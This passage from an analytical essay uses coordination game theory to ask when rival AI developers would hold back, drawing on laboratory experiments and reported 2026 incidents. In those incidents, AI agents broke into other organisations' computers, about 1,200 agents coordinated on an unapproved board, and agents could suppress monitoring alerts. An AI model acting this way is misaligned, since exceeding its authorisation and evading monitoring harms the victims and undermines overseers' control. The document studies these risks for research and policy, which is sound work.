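Dulleck's versions of the game also have an equilibrium in which players act on the messages. In it, their average payoff falls gradually as messages become less reliable instead of collapsing at the first small error. He doesn't claim that the particular ways his players lose count are especially intuitive, only that real reasoning of this kind is rough.

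Lederman thinks that even people who keep perfect count of the messages can reasonably attack. He imagines a general who has received four messages and knows the other has received three. This general sees exactly which levels of knowledge are missing, but thinks that any sensible person would attack after three messages, so he attacks too. The proof that he shouldn't assumes both that the generals are rational and that they commonly believe they are. In Lederman's argument, a rational general attacks only if he believes the other will.

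Lederman shows that the proof fails if this belief in each other's rationality holds only for a limited number of levels, however large. Both generals can then be rational and attack together without common belief that they will. Lederman accepts that generals in his model couldn't coordinate if they commonly believed each other to be rational. Since real people often coordinate, and have good reason to, he concludes that they don't have that common belief. Rational players can also coordinate in the email game if they aren't commonly certain that they are both rational.

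Doubt about each other's reasoning helps A and B coordinate even if A doesn't think B is careless. It is enough that, somewhere up the chain of beliefs about each other's beliefs, A thinks B might think A would hold back after a few messages anyway. But doubt about a rival's rationality can also be a reason not to trust it.

*Mutual knowledge of rationality in the electronic mail game* (Takamiya and Tanaka, 2006) makes the condition more exact. It shows that rational players can coordinate in the email game only if they share more levels of knowledge about the payoffs than about each other's rationality. If A and B each know that the other is rational, and each knows that the other knows it, they need at least three levels of shared knowledge about the danger. Even this is sufficient only for some patterns of belief. Two developers well known for thinking strategically might therefore need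 to exchange more messages than two that simply act on a clear warning.

### Students and chief executives

Heinemann and colleagues paid their students about €14 to €22 for a session of up to two hours. An AI company's board might be deciding the company's future, and might ask lawyers and economists to think through steps that a student would skip. In the canteen experiment, students on a course about how artificial agents reason about one another lost less money per round than the online players, but they also relied on a cutoff and were more confident in it. So expert advice might make a board more careful without leading it to the theorist's answer.

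Higher stakes may not make executives reason better. The online players in the canteen game could lose real money and the students could not, yet both groups switched from the canteen to the office at about the same time. The groups also differed in other ways, so this isn't a clean test. In Cabrales and colleagues' experiment, people moved towards the safe option more consistently when mistakes cost more, but they needed many rounds to learn to do so. A developer won't get 30 chances to decide whether to pause, so the early rounds of these experiments are probably the best guide to its behavior.

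A developer also knows its rival, whereas these students played anonymously, and past dealings can matter a great deal. Heinemann and colleagues found that students cooperated more readily when the safe option paid 20 if they had first played an easier version, in which it paid 50 and success took fewer people. Their cutoffs in the harder version were about 5 points lower than those of students who had started with it. Developers that had already carried out a small joint precaution might also find a larger one easier. Companies with a history of broken promises would presumably start with less trust than strangers in a laboratory.

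The number of developers matters too. In earlier experiments by John Van Huyck and colleagues, which Heinemann and colleagues describe, pairs coordinated on the best outcome even in unfavorable conditions. Groups of 14 to 16 failed when success required everyone to cooperate, unless they had first coordinated in another version of the game. Heinemann and colleagues never saw a group coordinate when success required more than 12 of its 15 members. There are fewer frontier developers than players in these larger groups, but results from pairs are too optimistic if one racing company is enough to make restraint fail.

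The students also knew their payoffs, or had an estimate with a known margin of error. A board has to guess both its own payoffs and its rival's. The laboratory results are therefore most useful for judging how far people depart from the theory once they agree on the payoffs.

### A rule for moving the cutoff

A developer's cutoff depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back before it has any specific reason to expect either choice. If that probability is *q*, the cutoff for A and B is (4 − 3*q*)/10. The laboratory results suggest two values for *q*:

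- **Private evidence.** Use one half, which keeps the cutoff at 25%.
- **Evidence that both have seen and know that both have seen.** Use two thirds, which lowers it to 20%.

For other payoffs, the estimated cutoff starts at the midpoint between the leadership's answers to the two questions about how much danger it would accept. With public evidence, it moves a third of the way from that midpoint towards the lower answer. If A and B have privately confirmed to each other that they have seen the danger, the cutoff is probably between 20% and 25%, but none of these experiments shows where in that range. If there are more than two developers and a single one racing can make restraint fail, the higher cutoffs for larger groups apply, such as 30% for three, and experiments with pairs don't justify lowering them.

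These figures are uncertain by several percentage points. In the private sessions, the four versions of Heinemann and colleagues' game gave cutoffs between 22% and 30%, and very accurate tests might lower the cutoff well below that range. People's choices also don't all change at either cutoff. When Cabrales and colleagues' students knew exactly what the payoffs were, and those payoffs were equivalent to a danger of 21%, they still chose the safe option more than a third of the time.

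It is reasonable to predict that two developers will race when both put the danger below 15%, because each would hold back only if it were more than 83% confident that the other would too. It is also reasonable to predict that they will hold back when both put the danger above 30%. Between those levels, a prediction should give odds. At 20%, A and B will probably race if their evidence is private. If it is public, the chance that they hold back is closer to 50%.

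## Applying the checks to the incidents of 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI systems built by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got into other organisations' computers, mostly while their developers were testing them. The developers had not intended the systems to attack those targets, so each case is misalignment evidence in the sense used so far. Rivals couldn't see this evidence for days or months. By the autumn much of it was public, and at least two of the companies had slowed some of their work.

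The incidents of 2026 resemble the position of A and B more closely than any earlier episode. They can't test the 25% cutoff directly, because no public figure exists for how much danger any one company's racing adds. But the dates show who could have known what, and the steps that followed show what kind of restraint public evidence produced.

### Who knew what, and when

A developer learns nothing from its server logs until someone reads them. Evidence is therefore private only from the day the developer notices what its system did to the day its rivals can read about it.

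KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists most of the disclosures by date. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's cases went back to April. In an August technical report, OpenAI gave dates for the attack on the AI company Hugging Face and for its own discovery of who was behind it. The June case is an allegation by the state of California, described in International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The Associated Press reported the probing of US government sites in September.

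| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it became public | Who outside knew earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude broke into three organisations | From April | During a review of 141,000 test runs, date unclear | 30 July | Possibly the outside partner in the tests |
| Google's Gemini broke into three companies | May | Unclear | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal, which had asked Google about it |
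| OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government sites (alleged) | June | Unclear | By 16 November | Unclear |
| OpenAI's agents probed US government sites | Summer | Unclear | About 25 September | Unclear |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | Hugging Face, which had detected an intrusion |
| Meta's Muse broke into another company | By early August | Unclear | 5 August | Possibly Irregular, the firm that ran the test |

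Only the Hugging Face case has a clear date in the third column. Hugging Face, the victim, detected the intrusion and made it public on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely attackers. It announced this the next day, about a week after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI hadn't approved. So OpenAI's systems had produced a great deal of evidence before the company understood what had happened.

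The other gaps were much longer. At least three months passed between Anthropic's first case and its announcement, and at least 15 weeks passed between Google's cases and Google's announcement. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reports that developers often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. One case on KTVU's list was reported by an outside research lab, Transluce, which evaluates AI systems. Transluce described attempts to hack a Canadian government website and said they resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, though it didn't confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

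Companies disclosed incidents soonest when an outsider already knew part of what had happened. The public record therefore probably overrepresents incidents with an outside victim or witness. If a system deceives its testers and nothing outside the company is affected, no outsider like Hugging Face will notice.

If the California allegation is right, systems from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each done something of this kind by the end of June, and none of the three companies had announced it. This matches the puzzle of A and B only if the companies had read their logs. If Anthropic found its cases in a review in July, it had no private evidence to act on in June, so neither secrecy nor doubt about rivals explains why it carried on.

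Silence was also hard to interpret. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta made their announcements within about two weeks of each other, which suggests that the first may have prompted the others to look or to speak. Google's came more than six weeks after Meta's. Suppose A starts out 60% sure that B has found something, as in the puzzle, and thinks that a developer with evidence announces it within a month half the time. After a silent month, A's confidence falls to 43%, further below the 67% it needs. Anyone who reasoned this way about Google in August would have become less worried about a company whose system had broken into three others in May. But if Google hadn't yet noticed the break-ins, they would still have been right about its likely behavior.

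### What an outside tester can know

Irregular, which KTVU describes as a startup calling itself the "first frontier security lab", ran the test in which Meta's system broke into another company. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a syndicated report on Anthropic's prospectus for its initial public offering, reports that Anthropic's tests also involved an outside partner.

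A firm that tests systems for several developers may know more than any of its clients. If it sees similar behavior in A's system and B's, it knows that both developers have evidence, while A and B would each still be 60% confident that the other does.

The tester could remove that doubt by telling both clients at the same time, as the mediator does with the two players in the email game. Telling only one would be no better than the leak in the puzzle. A commercial tester has little reason to do either, because it depends on clients who expect discretion and its contracts presumably require confidentiality.

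### California's count

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court under the state's consumer protection and public nuisance laws. In the complaint, according to International Business Times UK, the state says OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and they are not all confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on any of the state's claims.

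OpenAI replied that the state appeared to be singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company added that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

If the count is accurate, OpenAI had private evidence of dozens of cases while its rivals had read about only a handful. But a rival couldn't estimate *p* from that number without knowing what OpenAI counts as losing control, how serious the cases were, and how many tests produced them. Anthropic's three organisations came out of 141,000 runs, and there is no matching total of runs for OpenAI's 80.

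Bonta and Amodei also disagree about what the Hugging Face attack shows. Bonta called it "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI". If he is right, Anthropic and Google would learn little from it about their own systems. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called it a mistake to dismiss the attack as one company's failure, and thought every frontier developer should act as if it had happened to them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet's machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

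Everyone in the industry could read about the same attack and knew that the others could too. The attack was close to common knowledge, but what it implied about the danger was not, as in the earlier case of developers who interpret the same finding differently.

Some of the interpretation did become public. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", and Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the company's statement that capable agents, without proper safeguards, can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. Together with Amodei's essay, this goes some way towards establishing the publicly agreed minimum danger discussed earlier, which has to be at least 10% for A and B. But a developer can accept OpenAI's statement and still think that its own next system adds only 1%.

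### The restraint that followed

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back parts of their work. The table lists the main steps they took. Pretraining is the first stage of training a new model. Reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, trains the model by trial and error on many practice tasks, called environments.

| Step | Made public | Reason given | Conditional on rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
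| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks | 18 August | Safety after the Hugging Face attack | No |
| Anthropic suspends some cybersecurity tests and pauses its riskier training environments | 31 August | Its own test incidents | No |
| OpenAI pauses training of its latest models | About 25 September | More safeguards needed first | No |
| OpenAI stops the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Unauthorized behavior by the model | No |
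| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model by at least six weeks | 26 October and 30 November | Security of the model and its alignment | No |
| Anthropic tries a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve its successors | 30 November | Time to study the new model | No |
| Common limits on the pace of progress, proposed by Amodei | September | Time for safety work to catch up | Yes |

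Axios reported the first pause in August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The Associated Press reported the September pause in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*. It wrote that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company continued smaller-scale research during the delay. It also reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, mainly from the teams that handle reinforcement learning, pretraining and running the models, and was moving more than 100 others.

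Each company took its own steps without waiting for others, and only the last row of the table depends on rivals. Amodei unilaterally committed Anthropic to using the outside evaluators he was calling for, but wrote that common limits on pace needed coordination across the industry. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) likewise read the October prospectus as saying that Anthropic would do nothing alone to limit its pace beyond using the evaluators. But Anthropic had by then decided to delay a pretraining run, so it was willing to do somewhat more alone than that reading suggests.

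The pattern fits the theory in one respect. Anthropic was more likely to ask every developer to take a step when taking it alone would put Anthropic at a greater disadvantage. It is trying a 14-day wait by itself, while Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on all frontier developers. A developer would do this if it were willing to hold back further when it could count on its rivals to do the same, but also if it wanted a rule its competitors would find harder to meet.

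In the example, restraint means holding back the next, more capable system until the problem is understood. None of these steps does that. A developer that stops a release still has the system, and a pause in one kind of training allows other kinds to continue. Even Anthropic's delay didn't stop its product releases. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's September essay and that two more models followed on 9 November.

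According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, which carries an Associated Press report, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic would still be moving much faster than before, even with a six-week pause.

### Why hold back alone?

In the example, a developer would hold back regardless of what its rival did only if the danger were above 40%. The companies may have privately concluded that the danger was that high, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and believes that AI can be built safely, which is hard to reconcile with such a high estimate.

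A simpler answer is that holding back brings some benefits that don't depend on the rival, such as time to fix a security fault or a lower risk of a lawsuit. The example leaves these out. If they are worth *s*, racing against a rival that races is better only if 4 is greater than 10*p* + *s*. When *p* is 20%, a private benefit of more than 2 is enough to make a developer hold back even if its rival races. When *p* is 5%, where A and B would otherwise face a prisoner's dilemma, the benefit has to exceed 3.5.

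A developer can therefore have reason to pause alone if it is frightened, even with little else to gain, or if it has a lot to repair, even when it is calm. Shortening the pause doesn't by itself change this, because the ground lost and the danger avoided shrink in roughly the same proportion. But the first weeks probably go to the most urgent repairs, so *s* shrinks less, and a short pause is easier for a developer to justify taking alone than a long one.

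Several private benefits could have been at work in 2026, and the dates help in weighing them.

#### Repairing security faults

This alternative has the most direct support. In its prospectus, Anthropic attributed the delay to protecting its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and other intellectual property from theft. A developer has a strong commercial reason to do that even if its systems are perfectly aligned, because a thief who copies the weights wipes out its lead. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* describes new, highly restricted computing clusters meant to make the company's designs harder to steal.

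By 30 November Amodei was giving two reasons for the delay, security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he adds that no incident had prompted it. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic was also reviewing its training environments and pretraining data to improve alignment, which securing the weights wouldn't require. So repair explains much of the delay, and some of the repair was aimed at misalignment.

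The two are hard to separate, because a misaligned system can harm its own developer first. California alleges that agents compromised OpenAI's internal infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. A developer would want to fix that even if it cared nothing for anyone else.

#### Legal exposure

California's suit came too late to cause any of the steps in the table except perhaps Anthropic's 14-day wait, and Anthropic was not the defendant. Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena in October, after the company had paused training twice and stopped a release. Fear of lawsuits could still have played a part, since a company that has just hacked another one expects legal action. At some point a coalition of state attorneys general also demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office release *Attorney General Sunday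 Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently, and the state also wants an order changing how OpenAI works and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could matter far more. Still, nothing in the suit approaches the liability that would make a developer stop alone in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

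The suit may do more to change what developers reveal. Bonta's complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own publications, including an October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. OpenAI had promised in September to err on the side of transparency about such incidents "even when significance is uncertain". A lawyer at a rival company could reasonably conclude that any admission could be used as evidence against it. Saying nothing isn't safe either, because an attorney general can subpoena the information and publish it in a complaint.

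#### Share listings

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October, and the company's shares began trading on 19 November after a sale that raised $81 billion. Amodei announced the delay 11 days later. The prospectus had already mentioned, among the risks to the business, a delay of more than a month in pretraining a new frontier model. Tech Trenches treats the two as the same delay, which seems likely, and complains that Anthropic presented it to investors as a risk and to everyone else as leadership.

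Anthropic may have delayed the model to look responsible to investors, but it also had commercial reasons to release it sooner. More than 80% of its third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, so a later release means later sales. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". If US companies are about three months apart, six weeks is nearly half of that gap, so giving it up for a better share price would be odd.

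The share price rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but this is poor evidence that investors rewarded the delay. Tech Trenches notes that funds tracking an index had to buy the shares by that day's close. Mynavi News reports that investors also reacted to Amodei's remark that Claude was speeding up Anthropic's software work, and sold shares in other software companies.

A stock market listing can't explain OpenAI's steps well, since OpenAI reportedly plans to put off its own listing until 2027. A company preparing to list also has a reason to be accurate because, as Tech Trenches concedes, a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic therefore probably did delay something.

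#### Reputation with staff and customers

Amodei gives his own reason for acting first, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits do this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he's right, going first brings a private benefit in recruitment and also raises the chance that rivals follow, as in Rasmusen's repeated game.

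The only evidence for this is his account of his own company. The effect also depends on recruits being able to see the practice. They can check whether outside evaluators have desks at Anthropic, but, as Tech Trenches objects, nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training start in January.

#### Government and the law

The remaining explanation for the lack of joint restraint is legal and political. Amodei wrote in September that some forms of coordination on pace are "legally challenging" and would need government support. If officials oppose slowing down, or if competition law forbids rivals to agree on it, even two companies that trust each other completely will act separately.

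This explanation predicts the unilateral steps and lack of a common limit that occurred, but so does a theory in which each company doubts what the others will do. The absence of a joint slowdown therefore can't be counted as a success for the email game or the global game. It would be better evidence for those models if a government clearly permitted the companies to coordinate and they still didn't.

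### What a rival can learn from a pause

A developer that pauses because of what it has seen sends a signal to its rivals, and it gives up more by pausing than it would by making a statement. How much a rival can learn from the pause depends on how often the developer would have paused without that evidence.

Suppose B starts with the assumptions of the email game, where danger is either high (20%) or low (2%) and B's average estimate is 7.4%. B then learns that A has paused.

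| How often A would pause if danger is high | How often A would pause if danger is low | B's new estimate of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 16.3% |
| 90% | 50% | 9.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 7.4% |

In the first row, B would also hold back if it could be sure that A was still holding back. In the second row, A often pauses to repair its security or to please regulators, and B's estimate stays just below the 10% at which mutual restraint becomes possible. B then races even when it can see that A has paused.

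Anthropic's delay is closer to the second row. Amodei said that no incident or credible concern lay behind it, which told rivals that it was not a response to a finding. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to the first. OpenAI gave up a finished product because, according to KTVU, its own researchers were concerned about the model's unauthorized behavior. After 28 September, a rival that had been unsure whether OpenAI took its own evidence seriously had good reason to be more confident that it did.

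The argument that private evidence leads to restraint depends on there being some level of danger at which a developer would stop alone, so a rival would also like to know whether Anthropic has one. Amodei writes in his November essay that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Few chief executives have said as much, but the condition depends on what the company believes, and he doesn't say what evidence would lead it to that belief. Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus suggests that Anthropic would be reluctant to stop alone, because it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use its own AI systems to build the next ones.

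January may bring a more informative test, because Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. If it starts training on schedule, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it finished the work or a competitor's release pushed it to stop waiting. If it waits longer while rivals release stronger models, doubt about those rivals isn't what decides its pace. Even then, outsiders would need to have known before the delay began what the company planned to fix.

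## Making the evidence public in a form rivals can rely on

The incidents of 2026 were publicly reported, yet OpenAI and Anthropic still slowed their work separately. Even widely reported evidence can leave a developer unsure whether its rival believes it or expects anyone else to act on it. The designer of a disclosure has to decide how public it must be before A and B can each safely hold back, and then what it should contain and who should receive it.

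### How public is public enough

Two companies will never reach common knowledge in the strict sense, but they can reach common *p*-belief, a weaker condition in which *p* is the confidence required at every level. A single warning met this condition in the email game. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) introduced the idea.

As Morris explains, Monderer and Samet defined the idea through events that people are unlikely to miss, so nobody has to check these levels one by one. An event is 80%-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone is at least 80% confident that it has happened. If everyone is also at least 80% confident of some fact whenever the event happens, that fact is common 80%-belief whenever the event happens.

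Suppose a regulator sends the same report to A and B on the same morning, and each leadership has a 90% chance of taking it in. When both have done so, each is sure about itself and 90% confident about the other, so each is 90% confident that both have taken it in. This makes the event "both leaderships have taken in the report" 90%-evident, so each is also at least 90% confident that the other is 90% confident of it, and so on at every higher level.

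How confident A and B need to be depends on the payoffs. If the danger is certainly 20%, each needs to be 67% confident that the other will hold back before doing so itself. Now suppose the danger is 20% if a report is right and 2% if it is wrong. Holding back is worst when the report is wrong and the rival races, leaving a developer 3.8 worse off than if it had raced. When the report is right and the rival holds back, restraint leaves it 1 better off. If these were the only two possibilities, it would need odds of 3.8 to 1, or 79% confidence that the danger is real and that its rival is holding back.

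More confidence in the rival can make up for some doubt about the report.

| Confidence that the report is right | Average danger | Required confidence that the rival will hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 67% |
| 90% | 18% | 73% |
| 79% | 16% | 79% |
| 70% | 15% | 85% |
| 50% | 11% | 97% |
| 44% | 10% | 100% |

In this example, a developer needs only to be 79% confident that the danger is real and, separately, 79% confident that its rival will hold back, because the danger and the rival's choice affect the payoff independently. So when it is common 79%-belief that the report is right, mutual restraint is an equilibrium. Morris and Shin give the general argument. Suppose both developers follow a rule of holding back whenever they share this common belief. Each is then at least 79% confident that the danger is real, and at least 79% confident that its rival also shares the belief and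 will hold back, so holding back is its best choice.

Mutual racing is still an equilibrium too, so common belief makes restraint possible without guaranteeing it.

Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that people value this kind of publicity. Morris and Shin describe a 1998 study in which Michael Chwe noticed that advertisers pay unusually high prices per viewer during the Super Bowl. He found that the companies paying this premium tended to sell products that people want more when others have them too, such as the Apple Macintosh or beer, rather than products like batteries. The advertisers seem to be paying for each viewer to know that millions of others are watching. Morris and Shin also mention that important players in financial markets brief hundreds of people at once on conference calls, and that these calls move markets more than one-to-one briefings with the same content.

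### How a published estimate changes the cutoff

A report is rarely just right or wrong, so A and B would more often have a published estimate of the danger alongside their own private estimates. In the global game, where developers had only private estimates, the cutoff was 25%, so two developers that both measured the danger at 20% raced.

Morris and Shin work out when a published estimate makes mutual restraint an equilibrium again. Their condition uses the typical error of each private estimate, σ, and the typical error of the published one, τ. Both are fractions of the range in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both possible, which for A and B runs from 10% to 40% and is 30 points wide. There is only one equilibrium, whatever the published estimate, if

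(σ² / τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²) / (σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π

If the left side is larger than 2π, or about 6.3, there are several equilibria for some published estimates.

With a private error of 2 points, σ is 2/30, or 0.067. If the published estimate is accurate to 5 points, τ is 0.167 and the left side is 3.1, so there is still only one equilibrium. If it is accurate to 4 points, the left side is 7.8 and there are several equilibria. The change happens at about 4.2 points.

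That figure is for the most favorable case, a published estimate of 25%. Lower estimates have to be more accurate. At 20%, the error has to be below about 2.9 points. The table shows the lowest published estimate at which mutual restraint between A and B is possible, assuming their own tests agree with it.

| Typical error of the published estimate | Lowest estimate at which both can hold back |
|---|---|
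| 5 points or more | 25% |
| 4 points | 24.6% |
| 3 points | 20.5% |
| 2 points | 15.5% |
| 1 point | 11.6% |

The accuracy of the published estimate matters because it affects what a developer thinks its rival has seen. Suppose the published estimate of the danger is 20%, and a developer combines it with its own test to get 15%. To hold back, the developer needs to be 83% confident that its rival will too. If the published estimate is accurate to 2 points, the developer's own test must have given 10%, which looks like a fluke. The developer therefore expects its rival's test to have come out higher, and is 98% confident that the rival's combined estimate is above 15%. If the rival holds back whenever its estimate is above 15%, the developer can hold back too.

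If the published estimate is accurate only to 5 percentage points, the developer's own test must have given about 14%, which is not unusual. The developer is then only 62% confident that its rival's combined estimate is above 15%, so it races.

The more accurate the developers' private tests are, the more accurate the evaluator's published estimate has to be. If A's and B's own tests were accurate to 1 point instead of 2, a published estimate of 20% would have to be accurate to 2 points instead of 2.9, because each developer would rely more on its own test and expect its rival to do the same. An evaluator therefore can't know how accurate its estimate has to be without some idea of how accurate the developers' internal tests are. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, a set of lecture slides by Morris and Shin (2007), lists a similar criticism of the whole approach, which is that its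 conclusions depend on the relative accuracy of private and public signals, and this may be unknown in real life.

Like the shared forecast earlier, a published figure affects the developers' choices more than it affects their estimates. Morris and Shin call the size of this effect the publicity multiplier. Suppose the published estimate is 25%, accurate to 5 points, and a developer is exactly on the cutoff. If the published estimate were one point lower, a developer deciding alone would need its own test to read only 0.16 points higher to make up for it. With a rival to worry about, it would need a reading 2.9 points higher, 18 times as much.

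Nobody can yet estimate this danger to within 3 points, so these figures are best read as proportions. If private errors are about a fifteenth of the range in which both outcomes are possible, the published error has to be less than about a seventh of that range, or less than a tenth if the estimate is 20%.

Even a very accurate estimate leaves two outcomes possible. If the published estimate is 20%, accurate to 2 percentage points, there is one equilibrium in which both developers hold back unless their combined estimate is below about 10%, and another in which both race unless it is above about 40%. The laboratory results suggested that A and B would choose restraint about half the time if the 20% estimate were publicly known.

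An evaluator could improve those odds by publishing a recommendation with its estimate. A gains when B slows down, so it has reason to promise restraint whatever it plans to do. A neutral evaluator has no such incentive. If A expects B to follow the recommendation, A does best to follow it too. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) describes shared observations, social norms and laws as ways for people to make compatible choices independently. A public recommendation could work the same way.

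### What a disclosure needs

A disclosure that A and B can rely on must meet five requirements, each of which follows from the payoffs or from what the developers can infer about each other.

All sides have to see the evidence at the same time and know that the others are seeing it. If A gets the report first and passes it on, B is back to waiting for messages. Timing matters more as the number of rivals grows. If a single racing rival is enough to make restraint fail, a developer with a trustworthy report and one rival needs to be 67% confident that the rival has taken it in. With two rivals it needs to be 82% confident of each, and with five rivals 92%, assuming one company's chance of missing the report doesn't depend on another's. If the evaluator publishes on fixed dates, rivals also don't have to guess what silence means.

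Each side also has to trust the source, and the least trusting side matters most. Suppose everyone initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the danger is high. An evaluator raises an alarm 90% of the time when it is high and 10% of the time when it is low. After an alarm, the chance that the danger is high rises to 79%, which is just enough for each developer to hold back if it is also 79% confident that its rival will. If B suspects that the evaluator raises an alarm 30% of the time when the danger is low, B's estimate rises only to 56% after an alarm. B would then have to be 93% confident that A will hold back. Even if A trusts the evaluator completely, it may still have to race because B doesn't.

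Rosenstock suggests asking how easily a company could send a signal without doing what the signal is supposed to show. A statement of ethical commitment isn't a sufficient signal by itself, because it is informative only if companies that make such statements reliably keep them. An audit is harder to fake, although a company that chooses the auditor, sets the questions and can end the contract may still influence the result. Rosenstock also warns that a company may be unable to stay competitive if it sends signals costly enough to be convincing.

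The evidence has to cover every rival's systems, because B's choice depends on how much danger its own racing would add. Even if everyone accepts that A's system adds 20%, B will race if it thinks its own adds only 5%, and A should then race too. A report on A persuades B only if B thinks its own systems are similar. Amodei and California's attorney general disagreed about this kind of similarity after the Hugging Face attack.

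The developers need a common scale. If an evaluator publicly calls a result "concerning", A might take that to mean a danger of 25% and B might take it to mean 15%. Each developer's interpretation is private, so they are back to relying on private estimates. A published number helps only if both accept how the evaluator calculated it. Suppose a test is accurate to 2 points, but converting its result into a danger adds an error of 3 points. The combined error is 3.6 points, which is too large for mutual restraint to be possible at an estimate of 20%.

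Developers could avoid some of this by agreeing in advance what particular findings mean. For example, they might agree to treat the danger as at least 20% if a system disables its own monitoring during a test. The evaluator would then only have to report whether the system did this.

Finally, the evidence has to go to named people who can change a developer's pace. If sending the evaluator's report straight to the executives who approve training runs removed two of the four obstacles in the earlier example, 81% of warnings would get through instead of 66%. If the recipients were named publicly, rivals would also know whom to ask.

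### How existing arrangements compare

Developers and governments have tried or proposed several ways of sharing evidence, which the table compares on the five requirements. The ratings are judgments, and some depend on details the companies have not yet settled.

| Arrangement | All sides see it at once | Rivals can trust the source | Covers every rival | Common scale | Reaches decision-makers |
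|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 cross-evaluation | Yes | Partly | Two companies | No | Unclear |
| System cards | Yes | Weakly | Each developer covers its own models | No | Unclear |
| Frontier Model Forum exchanges | Members at most | Partly | Members only | No | Unclear |
| OpenAI's evaluator agreements | Once reports appear | Mostly | OpenAI only | No | Inside OpenAI |
| Amodei's evaluator proposal | Only if evaluators can publish | Mostly | If every developer joins | Not yet | Depends on who gets the findings |
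| White House Accord | No | Partly | Six companies | Not yet | Each company's own board |

#### Reports from the developers themselves

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests each had run on the other's models. The exercise showed that rivals can examine each other's systems without a regulator. But each company used its own tests, so the two sets of results had no common scale. The models were also already public, whereas the evidence most likely to matter comes from models still in training.

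System cards are reports that developers publish with new models, describing the tests they ran and the risks they found. They are the most regular public evidence in the industry, and rivals can read them on the day they appear. But the developer chooses the tests, writes the report and decides when to release the model, so a rival may reasonably believe the worrying findings while giving little weight to the reassuring ones.

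The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members have agreed to share information with each other about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. Private sharing may be enough here, because A and B don't need the public to know what they know. Telling the heads of all the leading developers about a finding together in one room would be better than issuing a press release that few of them read. But the group's sharing doesn't reach developers that aren't members, and exchanges between two members leave the others out.

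#### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI developers. These embedded evaluators could see problems during training, months before a system card is published.

OpenAI took a step in this direction in November, when it signed agreements with four outside organisations, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. Depending on the work, assessors can see copies of models saved during training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible. Each organisation has a different task:

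- Apollo Research will examine selected models, including unreleased ones, to see whether they could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them.
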